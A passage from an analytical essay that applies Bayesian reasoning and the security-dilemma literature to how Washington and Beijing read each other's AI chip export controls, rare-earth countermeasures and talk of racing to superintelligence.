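A greedy state would rather exploit a trusting rival than have both sides show restraint, while a security-seeking state prefers mutual restraint, but both are equally afraid of being exploited. Suppose Boria is security-seeking and thinks Alda is too with probability *t*. If a security-seeking Alda would show restraint and a greedy one would arm, Boria's expected payoff is 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from restraint and *t* from arming, so restraint is better only if *t* is above one half. A security-seeking Boria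 that gives Alda a 40 percent chance of being security-seeking will therefore arm, just as a greedy Boria would.

### How much a buildup proves

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a buildup it is:

$$P(\text{greedy}\mid\text{builds})=\frac{P(\text{greedy})\,P(\text{builds}\mid\text{greedy})}{P(\text{greedy})\,P(\text{builds}\mid\text{greedy})+P(\text{seeker})\,P(\text{builds}\mid\text{seeker})}$$

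The starting belief, P(greedy), is the *prior*. The chance that each type of state would build is a *likelihood*, and the revised belief is the *posterior*.

Suppose Alda's cabinet initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Boria is greedy. A greedy Boria would build a large data center with probability 0.95. A security-seeking Boria would build one with probability 0.80, because it has fears of its own and companies want to rent the computing power. Once Boria builds the data center, the cabinet should raise its estimate that Boria is greedy to 0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.56), or about 34 percent. Kydd is right that the cabinet should be more afraid than before, but here the probability rises by only about four percentage points.

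Now suppose one minister thinks the probability that a peaceful Boria would have built is only 0.30. By the same rule, this minister's estimate that Boria is hostile rises from 30 percent to about 58 percent. The arithmetic is sound and the prior is the same as everyone else's. The attribution error is in the likelihood, because the minister has underestimated how often a state with no hostile aims would do the same thing.

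A minister's bias shows in how far the minister's belief moved, not in the final level of suspicion. A colleague who started at 60 percent, perhaps after a career spent studying Borian invasions, and used the correct likelihoods would finish at 64 percent. The colleague would be more suspicious than the biased minister but would have made no mistake about the data center. The greater suspicion of Chinese survey respondents could likewise come from a different prior, a different likelihood or both.

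The error also compounds. If Boria keeps building, and each project is a fresh decision, the cabinet's belief that Boria is greedy should change as follows:

| Chance that a security seeker would build each time | After one project | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 34% | 38% | 42% |
| 0.30 | 58% | 81% | 93% |

After three projects, the biased minister is nearly certain of something that the evidence has left less likely than not.

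By the same numbers, if Boria had not built, the cabinet should have lowered its estimate of the chance that Boria was greedy from 30 percent to about 10 percent. The biased minister, who thinks peaceful states rarely build, should have lowered it to 3 percent. But when Boria doesn't build, ministers who distrust it tend to say that it must have run out of chips. If shortages are so common that even a greedy Boria would build only 30 percent of the time, then the biased minister can't treat building as evidence of greed, because the minister thinks a peaceful Boria would build just as often. Without separate evidence of a shortage, a minister can't consistently treat expansion as a sign of ambition and attribute restraint to a shortage.

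Yoder and Haynes tested whether people reason as Kydd's model assumes. Their laboratory subjects played the game in two rounds with different stakes, so they could learn about each other in the first. In theory, two security seekers can always find opening stakes that let them identify each other, however little trust they start with. The subjects did learn from cooperative moves, but they cooperated significantly less often than the model predicts, especially when they started with little trust. Unlike the surveys of Americans and Chinese, the experiment had a known right answer to compare people's choices with. Still, subjects who expected their partners to be confused by the game had a decent reason to hold back, so their caution may not have come from misjudging their partners' character.

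### Forgetting one's own pressure

The chance that a peaceful Boria would build depends on how threatened it feels. Suppose it would build with probability 0.95 if it felt threatened by Alda and 0.20 if it felt safe. The cabinet's figure of 0.80 (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20) then implies an 80 percent chance that a peaceful Boria feels threatened. The biased minister's figure of 0.30 implies a chance of only about 13 percent.

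If Alda built a large data center first, and Boria could see it, even 80 percent may be too low. Suppose seeing the data center made a peaceful Boria certain to feel threatened. Both types of Boria would then build with probability 0.95, so Boria's buildup would give no information about its aims and the posterior would stay at 30 percent.

Forgetting this is probably the most common form of the attribution error between rivals, because people overestimate how clearly others can see their intentions (the illusion of transparency). Jervis quotes an example from the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO. Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth." Senator Tom Connally agreed, comparing the treaty to a law against burglary, which would worry only burglars.

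Acheson's argument implied that a peaceful Soviet Union would almost certainly not object, so any objection proved that it was not peaceful. He was trying to persuade the Senate to approve a treaty, however, and may not have believed anything so simple. The Soviet Union could still have been dangerous even if this reasoning was bad. Jervis reports that American military officers were once divided over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or only to expand, but that less than 20 years later, by the 1970s, 36 percent of them considered its motives primarily defensive.

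Observers can also make the opposite error and overestimate how likely a satisfied state would be to act as the rival does. The British who excused Hitler's early moves made this error, partly, Jervis thinks, because of what they believed had caused World War I. By January 1939, Neville Chamberlain was reasoning better. When Mussolini told him that Hitler was rearming for defense, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what it wanted more weapons for.

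Chamberlain's question is a good one because it concerns how much a security seeker would need, but an observer who misjudges that need can still reach the wrong answer. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) describes how China interpreted the "pivot to Asia", President Barack Obama's decision to shift more American forces to the region. Washington was responding to China's growing military power, but Beijing thought the American forces already there were sufficient for their stated purposes, so it saw the additional ones as hostile. Jervis warns that inferences like this are especially likely to be wrong, because a state that underestimates the threat it poses will also underestimate how many weapons its rival needs.

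### Caution without bias

A cabinet can have an accurate belief about Boria and still prepare for the worst, as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. Let *M* be the cost of missing a real threat and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Alda should treat Boria as hostile when the expected cost of missing a threat is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

$$p\,M>(1-p)\,F,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

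Here *p* is the probability that Boria is greedy. Suppose Alda would lose 100 units if it missed a threat, and 25 units in unneeded weapons and lost trade if it acted on a false alarm. The threshold is 25 ÷ 125, or 20 percent. Alda should guard against Boria whether *p* is 34 or 58 percent, so the biased minister and the rest of the cabinet would vote for the same policy.

This calculation leaves out the spiral that a false alarm can start if Boria is peaceful. Jervis argues that reacting quickly and severely to a rival's weapons does harm mainly through lost cooperation and the danger of needless arms races and wars, and that the price of one's own weapons matters less. Suppose a false alarm has a 50 percent chance of starting an arms race that means a loss of 100 units for Alda. That raises *F* from 25 to 75, and the threshold rises to 75 ÷ 175, or 43 percent. The bias now changes Alda's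 policy, since it would treat Boria as an enemy at the biased estimate of 58 percent when it should hold back at 34 percent.

The chance that a false alarm starts a spiral is hard to estimate. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) distinguishes public misperceptions, which eventually lead to cooperation, from private ones, which lead to conflict. Roughly, a misperception is public when both sides know about it. If Alda mistook a weather satellite for a weapon and responded angrily, Boria could make allowances if it knew about the mistake; otherwise the response would look unprovoked.

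Hawks and doves may also disagree about how much their country stands to lose, even when they agree about the rival's character. In the American debate over whether to rush to develop the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". In Jervis's account, the two sides differed over *M*, so a dove who accused the hawks of misreading Moscow would not have answered their argument.

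Offensive realists argue that states have to assume the worst about one another because they cannot be sure of a rival's intentions. Glaser objects in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that this is bad logic, because a state that has learned nothing new about its rival should not change its estimate. Assuming the worst may also be bad policy. With the spiral included and *p* at 34 percent, Alda loses about 50 units on average (0.66 × 75) by treating Boria as hostile and about 34 by holding back.

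Both the formula and Bayes' rule, as used here, assume that Boria is either greedy or afraid. In the Foreign Affairs essay, Glaser argues that many states are both, probably including China and Russia. In his example, Russia attacked Ukraine because it believed Ukraine should be Russian and because NATO's expansion made it feel threatened. Such a state will exploit weakness, but the weapons needed to deter it also frighten it, which may make it harder to deter. A government that notices only the greed will draw "unduly negative conclusions", while one that notices only the fear will take too many risks. Alda would do better to ask how much of Boria's behavior its own restraint could change than whether Boria is greedy or afraid.

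### When defense looks like offense

How well a buildup reveals its builder's aims depends largely on what the state is building. Jervis combined two questions, whether outsiders can distinguish offensive from defensive forces and whether attacking is easier than defending, to get four cases:

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offense and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Security seekers buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma remains, but both states can be fairly safe. |
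| **Offense and defense look different** | Security seekers can avoid threatening others, but aggression may pay. Others get some warning. | Doubly stable. |

Europe before World War I came close to the doubly dangerous case. Jervis thinks most of history has been closer to one in which defenders have the advantage but outsiders can't easily tell offensive from defensive forces. In that case, outsiders may still learn something about a state's aims from how much it spends, even if they can't from the type of weapon.

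A state's weapons are better evidence of its motives when offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. If only a greedy state would want a weapon, buying it is strong evidence of greed, and not buying it is reassuring. But few weapons are useful only to greedy states. Jervis points out that criminals as well as police officers use bulletproof vests, and that Egypt needed air defenses to attack Israel in 1973. A security seeker may also want offensive weapons, for instance to recover territory it loses early in a war or to keep a promise to an ally.

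Alda and Boria may disagree about which of the four cases they are in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting" and that assessments of its capabilities are often far off, so governments are likely to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. Which case applies also depends on where a war would be fought. Glaser thinks the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons make the security dilemma very mild between the American and Chinese homelands, but he considers it dangerous over Taiwan. Even purely defensive weapons there could alarm Beijing, because they might make Taiwan more willing to declare independence.

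### When a company looks like an army

Outsiders can recognize a tank as military, but they have to work out whether a data center is. In the Oxford master's thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) calls the ease of separating a technology's military uses from its civilian ones *dual-use distinguishability*. Earlier writers mostly judged this by the technology itself. A general-purpose AI model, for example, is harder to classify than one that only reads medical scans. Kot says governments also look at the company that has the technology and the country where that company operates.

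Two features of a country matter most in Kot's theory. The first is how far its companies have to serve the state's aims. If Boria's government can appoint a company's managers or veto its decisions, the company's civilian customers shouldn't reassure Alda much, because the government could redirect the computing power later. The second is how closely the civilian and military industries are connected. If the armed forces routinely adopt commercial products, a civilian advance today may become a military one next year, even without any pressure on the company.

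In China, the ties between state and business are the more obvious source of doubt. Kot's indicators include Communist Party organizations inside private companies, cheap state loans, and "golden shares" (small stakes that can give the government a veto). American companies answer mainly to private investors, but Kot warns against drawing the contrast too sharply, because subsidies and tax breaks can also steer companies toward a government's aims without an order.

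The United States compares less well on ties between civilian and military industry. American officials worry about *military-civil fusion*, China's policy of joining its civilian and defense industries and research. Yet Kot cites research finding that public and private institutions are more deeply integrated in American defense innovation than in Chinese. The Pentagon has a Defense Innovation Unit to bring in commercial technology, and American AI companies that once refused military work have increasingly accepted it. Since the late 1990s, China has regarded the American system as both a threat and a model to copy. China's prominent national policy of fusion may even suggest that its two sectors were still rather separate, since a government has less need to order integration that already exists.

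American analysts can reasonably wonder whether a Chinese cloud company is free to refuse its government, and Chinese analysts how independent an American cloud company is of the Pentagon. Neither group can learn much about the other country's intentions just from seeing it build data centers.

Kot partly acknowledges a weakness in the theory, which is that distinguishability is a perception and hostility can shape it. In 1909 a group of governments tried to separate purely military goods from those that also had peaceful uses, to regulate what navies could seize. They abandoned the distinction as soon as World War I began, because in a total war almost anything helps the enemy. Kot also notes that the United States worries less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress. This could be because military and civilian uses are easier to tell apart in Taiwan's industry,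 but it is surely also because Washington doesn't expect Taiwan to attack anyone. Kot uses the history of American export controls to test the theory only on Washington's view of China, not on Beijing's view of the United States.

Ambiguous evidence leaves more room for bias because it doesn't correct a wrong likelihood. If Boria masses landing craft opposite an Aldan island, all ministers will agree that a peaceful Boria would be unlikely to do so. But sensible people could put the chance that a peaceful Boria would build a data center anywhere from 0.30 to 0.95, and the posterior falls from 58 percent to 30 percent across that range. Ministers can therefore choose a figure that suits their existing opinion of Boria without contradicting the evidence.

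### Four questions to ask about a real case

Nobody can give exact probabilities for a real government, but four questions can help show whether an official's reading of a rival contains the attribution error.

1. **What did the observer see?** A satellite photograph can show a building and its power lines. "Boria is building a war machine" already includes a conclusion about what the building is for, and later reports may repeat the conclusion as though someone had photographed it.

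2. **What aim did the observer infer?** A government may want to lead in AI to get rich, to avoid being attacked or to coerce its neighbors. Only the wish to coerce is greedy in Glaser's sense. Evidence that Boria wants to be ahead is therefore not yet evidence that it would misuse its lead.

3. **Would the observer judge its own side alike for the same act?** In a 1903 British army memo quoted by Jervis, a British railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, would bring a "defensive advantage", while a Russian railway to the same place would bring an "offensive" one. Geography may justify some of the difference, because Britain was worried about an attack on India. But the memo also failed to mention the possibility that neither side would build. The same test applies to AI. As *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) observes, advocates of an American race to superintelligence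 say that the United States must keep an adversary from gaining a decisive military advantage, and do not appeal to expansion. If that is a good enough reason for a peaceful United States to race, it would be a good enough reason for a peaceful China.

4. **What evidence would tell the explanations apart?** It has to be something that a greedy state and a frightened one would do differently. Jervis notes that states find a rival's new railway more alarming if it has no commercial value, so it would help to know whether Boria's data center has paying customers. Timing matters too. Van Jackson, a former Pentagon strategist, suggests in Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* (2023) that American officials ask of each unwelcome Chinese move, "To what extent are they responding to what we are doing?" If Boria planned its center before Alda announced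 one, Alda's center can't have caused it. If Boria's spending rises and falls with Alda's, fear becomes a better explanation, although a greedy state trying to stay ahead might follow the same pattern. Restraint that would cost a greedy state more than a peaceful one would be better evidence, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models how a state developing powerful AI might try to send such a signal.

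## How do Washington and Beijing read each other's chip policies?

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a license to send China the most advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, or machinery for making them. The rule also covered chips that foreign companies made with American technology, and it barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips without permission. The restricted chips included Nvidia's A100 and H100, which most developers then used to train large AI models.

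American officials described the rule as a narrow response to China's military modernization, while Chinese officials described it as containment. They have repeated this argument over most of the changes since. When China limits exports, Chinese officials cite national security and American officials complain of coercion.

### From named buyers to a whole country

Since the 1990s, American export policy had depended on distinguishing civilian buyers in China from military ones. Kot gives the example of the 1996 rules on powerful computers. Without a license, an American company could sell a civilian buyer in China a machine rated at up to 7,000 million operations per second, but a military buyer only one rated at up to 2,000 million. In 2007 the Commerce Department confirmed that it would approve exports for civilian use and generally refuse those that would directly help China's armed forces.

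One tool for separating buyers was the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that American companies may not supply without a license. Kot sorted its Chinese entries by the reason officials gave for each:

| Reason given | May 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use in China | 132 | 712 |
| Diversion of goods to Russia | 2 | 132 |
| Other diversion | 48 | 139 |
| Human rights abuses | 0 | 76 |

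Kot points out that military use accounts for 66 percent of the additions, but its share of all entries fell from 73 percent in 2019 to 67 percent in 2025. The list grew almost sixfold over that period because officials found more reasons of every kind to restrict Chinese companies. By April 2025 China had 1,065 entries, compared with 1,083 for Russia, which was fighting a war in Ukraine, and 185 for the United Arab Emirates, which ranked third.

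These counts record what American officials alleged, and the officials sometimes had mixed motives. The steep rise began in May 2019, when the first Trump administration listed the telecommunications company Huawei, mainly for violating sanctions on Iran. Kot thinks the administration also wanted leverage in trade talks. The smartphone maker Xiaomi sued after the Pentagon put it on a similar list of alleged military companies, and the Pentagon took Xiaomi off the list. The removal doesn't show that the allegation was false, because some analysts suspected that the Pentagon gave way to avoid revealing classified intelligence.

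When companies are listed one at a time, an unlisted company can buy chips and pass them on to a listed one. The October 2022 rule instead applied to all of China and included ordinary commercial chips not adapted for military use. Kot quotes two export control experts, Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, who concluded that the US government now saw China's ability to make advanced chips as a danger "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use."

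Kot attributes the change to Xi Jinping's efforts to enlist private companies in China's military and strategic aims, which made it harder for American officials to tell civilian buyers from military ones. But the history supports Kot's caveat that hostility can shape such judgments. In the 1980s, when the United States wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union, it supplied China with torpedoes and artillery-locating radar, so it had little reason to care whether a Chinese computer buyer had military ties.

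American officials had also sometimes been too trusting. In Kot's account, Western commentators in the 1990s assumed that trade would make Chinese companies steadily more independent of the government, and overlooked how much control it had kept. Some of the later suspicion may therefore have corrected that error.

### Tighter rules and licensed sales

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by designing slightly weaker chips for China, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the limits to cover those too. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The Trump administration declined to enforce it.

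In December 2025 Donald Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an improved version of the H100. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the license records in November 2026. The licenses covered 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. Both companies, along with two other buyers, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*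 (2026), although some approved buyers were added to the list only after getting their licenses.

Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that the quantity was "trivial" (*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of its licensed chips in one quarter before halting shipments in November (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

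The licenses fit neither government's account very well. Officials would be unlikely to have approved 150,000 chips for Tencent if they were certain it was arming the Chinese military, or to have approved any if they were set on containing Chinese AI. Money and disagreement inside the US government explain the sales better. Kessler pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to reporting summarized in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

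Chips have also reached China illegally. Nvidia long denied this, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he now believed people were smuggling computers with its chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after finding that the company did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

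Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H200s. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass chips on.

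This rule again suggests a divided government. Kessler's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, but the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

### A military measure or containment?

In November 2022 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that the chip controls were aimed at China's military capacity and that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China." In April 2023 Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, said that their purpose was not to "stifle China's economic and technological modernisation" (both quoted in Kot). US officials had some evidence of a military danger. According to the Commerce Department, the Chinese military had used supercomputers to improve the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles.

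The controls covered a narrow range of goods, but they applied to civilian as well as military buyers, and some American officials described a broader aim. Three weeks before the 2022 rule, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible."

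Chinese officials concluded that the rule was meant to keep the United States ahead. The day after it came out, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. Officials still say much the same. Guo Jiakun, another spokesperson, called the November 2026 rule "typical economic coercion," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said Washington had "generalized the concept of national security," according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

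Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025) that people in China see the American measures as an effort to contain Chinese AI, preserve American hegemony and deny China a legitimate right to technological progress.

The first of those three charges has become hard to dispute. According to its text, the November 2026 rule will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced AI models on American chips, whatever the models are for. Morrison Foerster's lawyers, who have no reason to take Beijing's side, describe the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' frontier AI for "military and civilian purposes." The rule does exempt recommender systems, the software that picks which video or product to show a customer, but that is the kind of AI that matters least to a strategic rival.

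Chinese officials are right that the controls are broad, but Washington could be trying to contain China's AI without seeking hegemony. The Commerce Department gives military reasons for restricting civilian models, because the same model could help design weapons, break into computer networks or spread disinformation. American officials would try to hold back all of China's most advanced AI if they wanted permanent supremacy, but they would do the same if they feared only Chinese weapons and could not tell which companies would help build them.

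### What does military-civil fusion achieve?

Much of the American case for treating China as a single buyer rests on China's policy of military-civil fusion. In practice, the policy opens defense contracts to private companies, has civilian and military researchers share work, and steers investment toward technologies with both civilian and military uses. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said that Chinese law required companies and researchers to share technology with the military. By Kot's count, American officials cited the policy by name when they added 175 Chinese entities to the Entity List. They cited it again in the October 2023 update to the chip controls.

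Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in 2021 that American officials often mistook China's ambitions for military-civil fusion for accomplishments, and that private companies still faced real barriers to defense work. Later Georgetown University research on Chinese military contracts found that state-owned groups were still prominent in AI, but so were many private companies and civilian universities. The American worry that Chinese companies help the military therefore has a factual basis, but a cloud company's Chinese nationality doesn't prove that it works for the army.

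American defense agencies also rely on private technology companies. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for cloud computing work worth up to $9 billion, and in 2025 it gave AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to Kot, American officials who wanted looser export controls in the 1990s argued that lost sales in China would hurt American technology firms and therefore the military, which depended on them. A Chinese analyst who accepted that argument could count Nvidia's profits as part of American military strength.

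American companies have more freedom than Chinese ones to refuse military work. Google let a Pentagon AI contract lapse after its employees protested in 2018, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing that publicly. But this may not reassure Chinese officials. Kot suggests that Marxist theory, which treats the state as a servant of business owners, could make them doubt that American companies are ever really separate from their government. Kot offers this only as an idea for future research.

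### How each side explains China's countermeasures

China's drive to make its own chips began before the American controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for replacing foreign components. American officials took the plan as evidence that China wanted to dominate advanced industries and use the resulting technology in its military. Chinese officials say that a country shouldn't depend on suppliers who can cut it off. The American controls made that explanation much more convincing, because they cost Huawei its suppliers.

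Beijing kept to the policy even when Washington offered chips. It admitted H200s only case by case, and most of each buyer's American allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Meanwhile, domestic chips took over the market. A suspicious American could conclude that China is preparing for a confrontation in which it expects to lose access to foreign chips. A Chinese official could reply that Nvidia stopped shipping three months later, which is the risk the policy guards against.

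China has security objections to the chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, had a hidden "back door" that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied it, and the regulator published no evidence. The concern had some basis, because members of the US Congress had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, though American skeptics suspected a pretext for helping Huawei sell its own chips. Also in July, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that the aim was to sell enough chips to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology, which gave Chinese officials a good reason to avoid Nvidia's chips even if they were secure.

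China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, so restricting their export is its strongest countermeasure. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses to export seven of them. In October it added five more and, for the first time, claimed control over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The newsletter article *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift, 2026) notes that the United States has long claimed similar powers over chips.

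Chinese officials said that rare earths have military uses, that they would approve legitimate civilian requests, and that the United States had provoked them. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called the October measures a grab for power over the world's supply chains and an exercise in economic coercion. The Chinese explanation looks better when both countries' actions are in order:

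| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2–3, 2024 | Restricts advanced memory chips and lists about 140 more organizations | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Sharply raises tariffs | Requires licenses for seven rare earths |
| September 30 to October 9, 2025 | Extends Entity List limits to companies that listed companies own | Announces its broadest rare-earth controls |
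| November 2025 | Suspends the ownership rule for a year | Suspends the October controls and the 2024 ban for about a year |
| November 9, 2026 | Extends its suspension to January 10, 2027 | Extends its suspension of the October controls to the same date |
| November 16–24, 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips | Threatens countermeasures, then extends its suspension of the 2024 ban |

China tightened its controls within days of American moves and eased them when the United States eased its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has the same expiration date as the Chinese suspension. A week after the remote access rule, China was still keeping its mineral export restrictions suspended. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) gives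 the new end date as January 27.

This doesn't prove that China was only reacting. Officials could hardly have drafted the October 2025 controls in nine days, so they had probably prepared them earlier and waited for an occasion. Civilian buyers were also hurt. In May 2025 a shortage of rare-earth magnets stopped Ford's production of Explorers in Chicago for a week, which is hard to explain as a precaution against military use. Beijing may have wanted leverage over the whole American economy, and the shortage gave it some.

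### Putting both readings through the four questions

Observers on both sides often state inferences as if they were observations. Senators at the December hearing had evidence that chips were reaching China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, warning against letting "the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us." That may be happening, but smuggling is weak evidence for it. Chinese companies would want the best chips, and some would break American law to get them, whether China was greedy or only wanted to be safe. Smuggling shows that the controls are being evaded, which is a good reason to enforce them better, but it should barely change anyone's estimate of China's aims.

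Chinese officials similarly went beyond the evidence in November. They had seen a rule that required licenses but exempted recommender systems and came with a promise to review applications case by case. In their reported remarks, they described the rule as suppression and mentioned neither the exemption nor the promise.

In inferring the other's aims, each side also conflates motives that Glaser's theory separates. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said the race was about preserving American "sovereignty and dominance for generations to come." A security-seeking state wants sovereignty, but a Chinese listener would probably remember the word "dominance." Likewise, Made in China 2025 shows a wish to lead in advanced industry but does not show a wish to coerce anyone.

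Washington and Beijing describe similar policies differently depending on whose they are. Chinese officials denounced the remote access rule as "long-arm jurisdiction" a year after announcing controls that applied to foreign factories. American officials treat Chinese chip subsidies as a bid for dominance, but in 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the American chip industry, largely to reduce dependence on Asian factories. In 2025 the US government bought about a tenth of Intel, and the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. If a Chinese ministry held a stake in such a company, Americans would probably cite it as evidence of military-civil fusion.

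Some of the difference in treatment is fair, because American chip controls mostly deny China the newest products, while China's rare-earth controls can stop an ordinary car factory. But the American controls have lasted four years, and China has suspended its broadest controls for most of their existence.

Each side also starts the story with something the other did. The American account tends to begin with Made in China 2025 and military-civil fusion, and to treat what China did after 2022 as a continuation of those policies. It leaves out how the controls strengthened the case for both, since a government that can't buy advanced chips has more reason to subsidize its own and to recruit private companies. The Chinese account begins with Huawei or the 2022 rule. It leaves out China's use of supercomputers for weapons research and a fusion policy that gives foreigners good reason to suspect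 private companies. Xiao goes further than the ministries by acknowledging that China's industrial plans and military rise made American officials wary, but says they feared for American leadership, which makes their fear sound like ambition.

The licenses that the Commerce Department grants under the November 2026 rule would be the most useful American evidence of whether fear or greed drives US chip policy. If Chinese hospitals and carmakers can rent large amounts of computing power under inspection while companies with military contracts can't, the military explanation will look much stronger. If the department refuses nearly everyone, Beijing's reading will look stronger. Chinese officials could offer similar evidence by publishing how quickly they approve rare-earth licenses for civilian buyers. They still require licenses for the seven metals they restricted in April 2025, including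 two used in magnets for both electric cars and missiles.

The suspensions that expire on January 10, 2027, are less informative, because each government could extend them out of fear or goodwill, or to keep a threat in reserve. Global Rift called China's extension "a reminder of who holds the switch." That may be right, but someone who sees a suspension as a threat would have found its expiration at least as threatening.

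## Does each side think the other is racing to superintelligence?

Washington and Beijing care about chips partly because of the AI models that can be trained on them. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence would go far beyond it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *dominance doctrine* for the belief that whoever develops such AI first will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. People who hold this belief expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing. They then expect it to design weapons that could cheaply neutralize an opponent's defenses. They also assume that the winners will stay in control of their AI.

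A government that accepts this doctrine would see a rival racing to superintelligence as one of the greatest threats it could face. Many American officials and executives talk as if China were doing so. Chinese officials accuse the United States of wanting to dominate AI, but they say much less about superintelligence.

### What Americans say about China

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells AI to armed forces. Earlier that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, that the free world's "very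 survival" would be at stake in the race to AGI.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects similar statements from the following year. At a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030." Google, writing to the same office, referred more mildly to a "global AI competition." That September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told senators that the "comfortable" US lead of 2020 had begun to shrink significantly by 2024, according to The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025).

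The language became blunter in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard." In September Donald Trump said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead.

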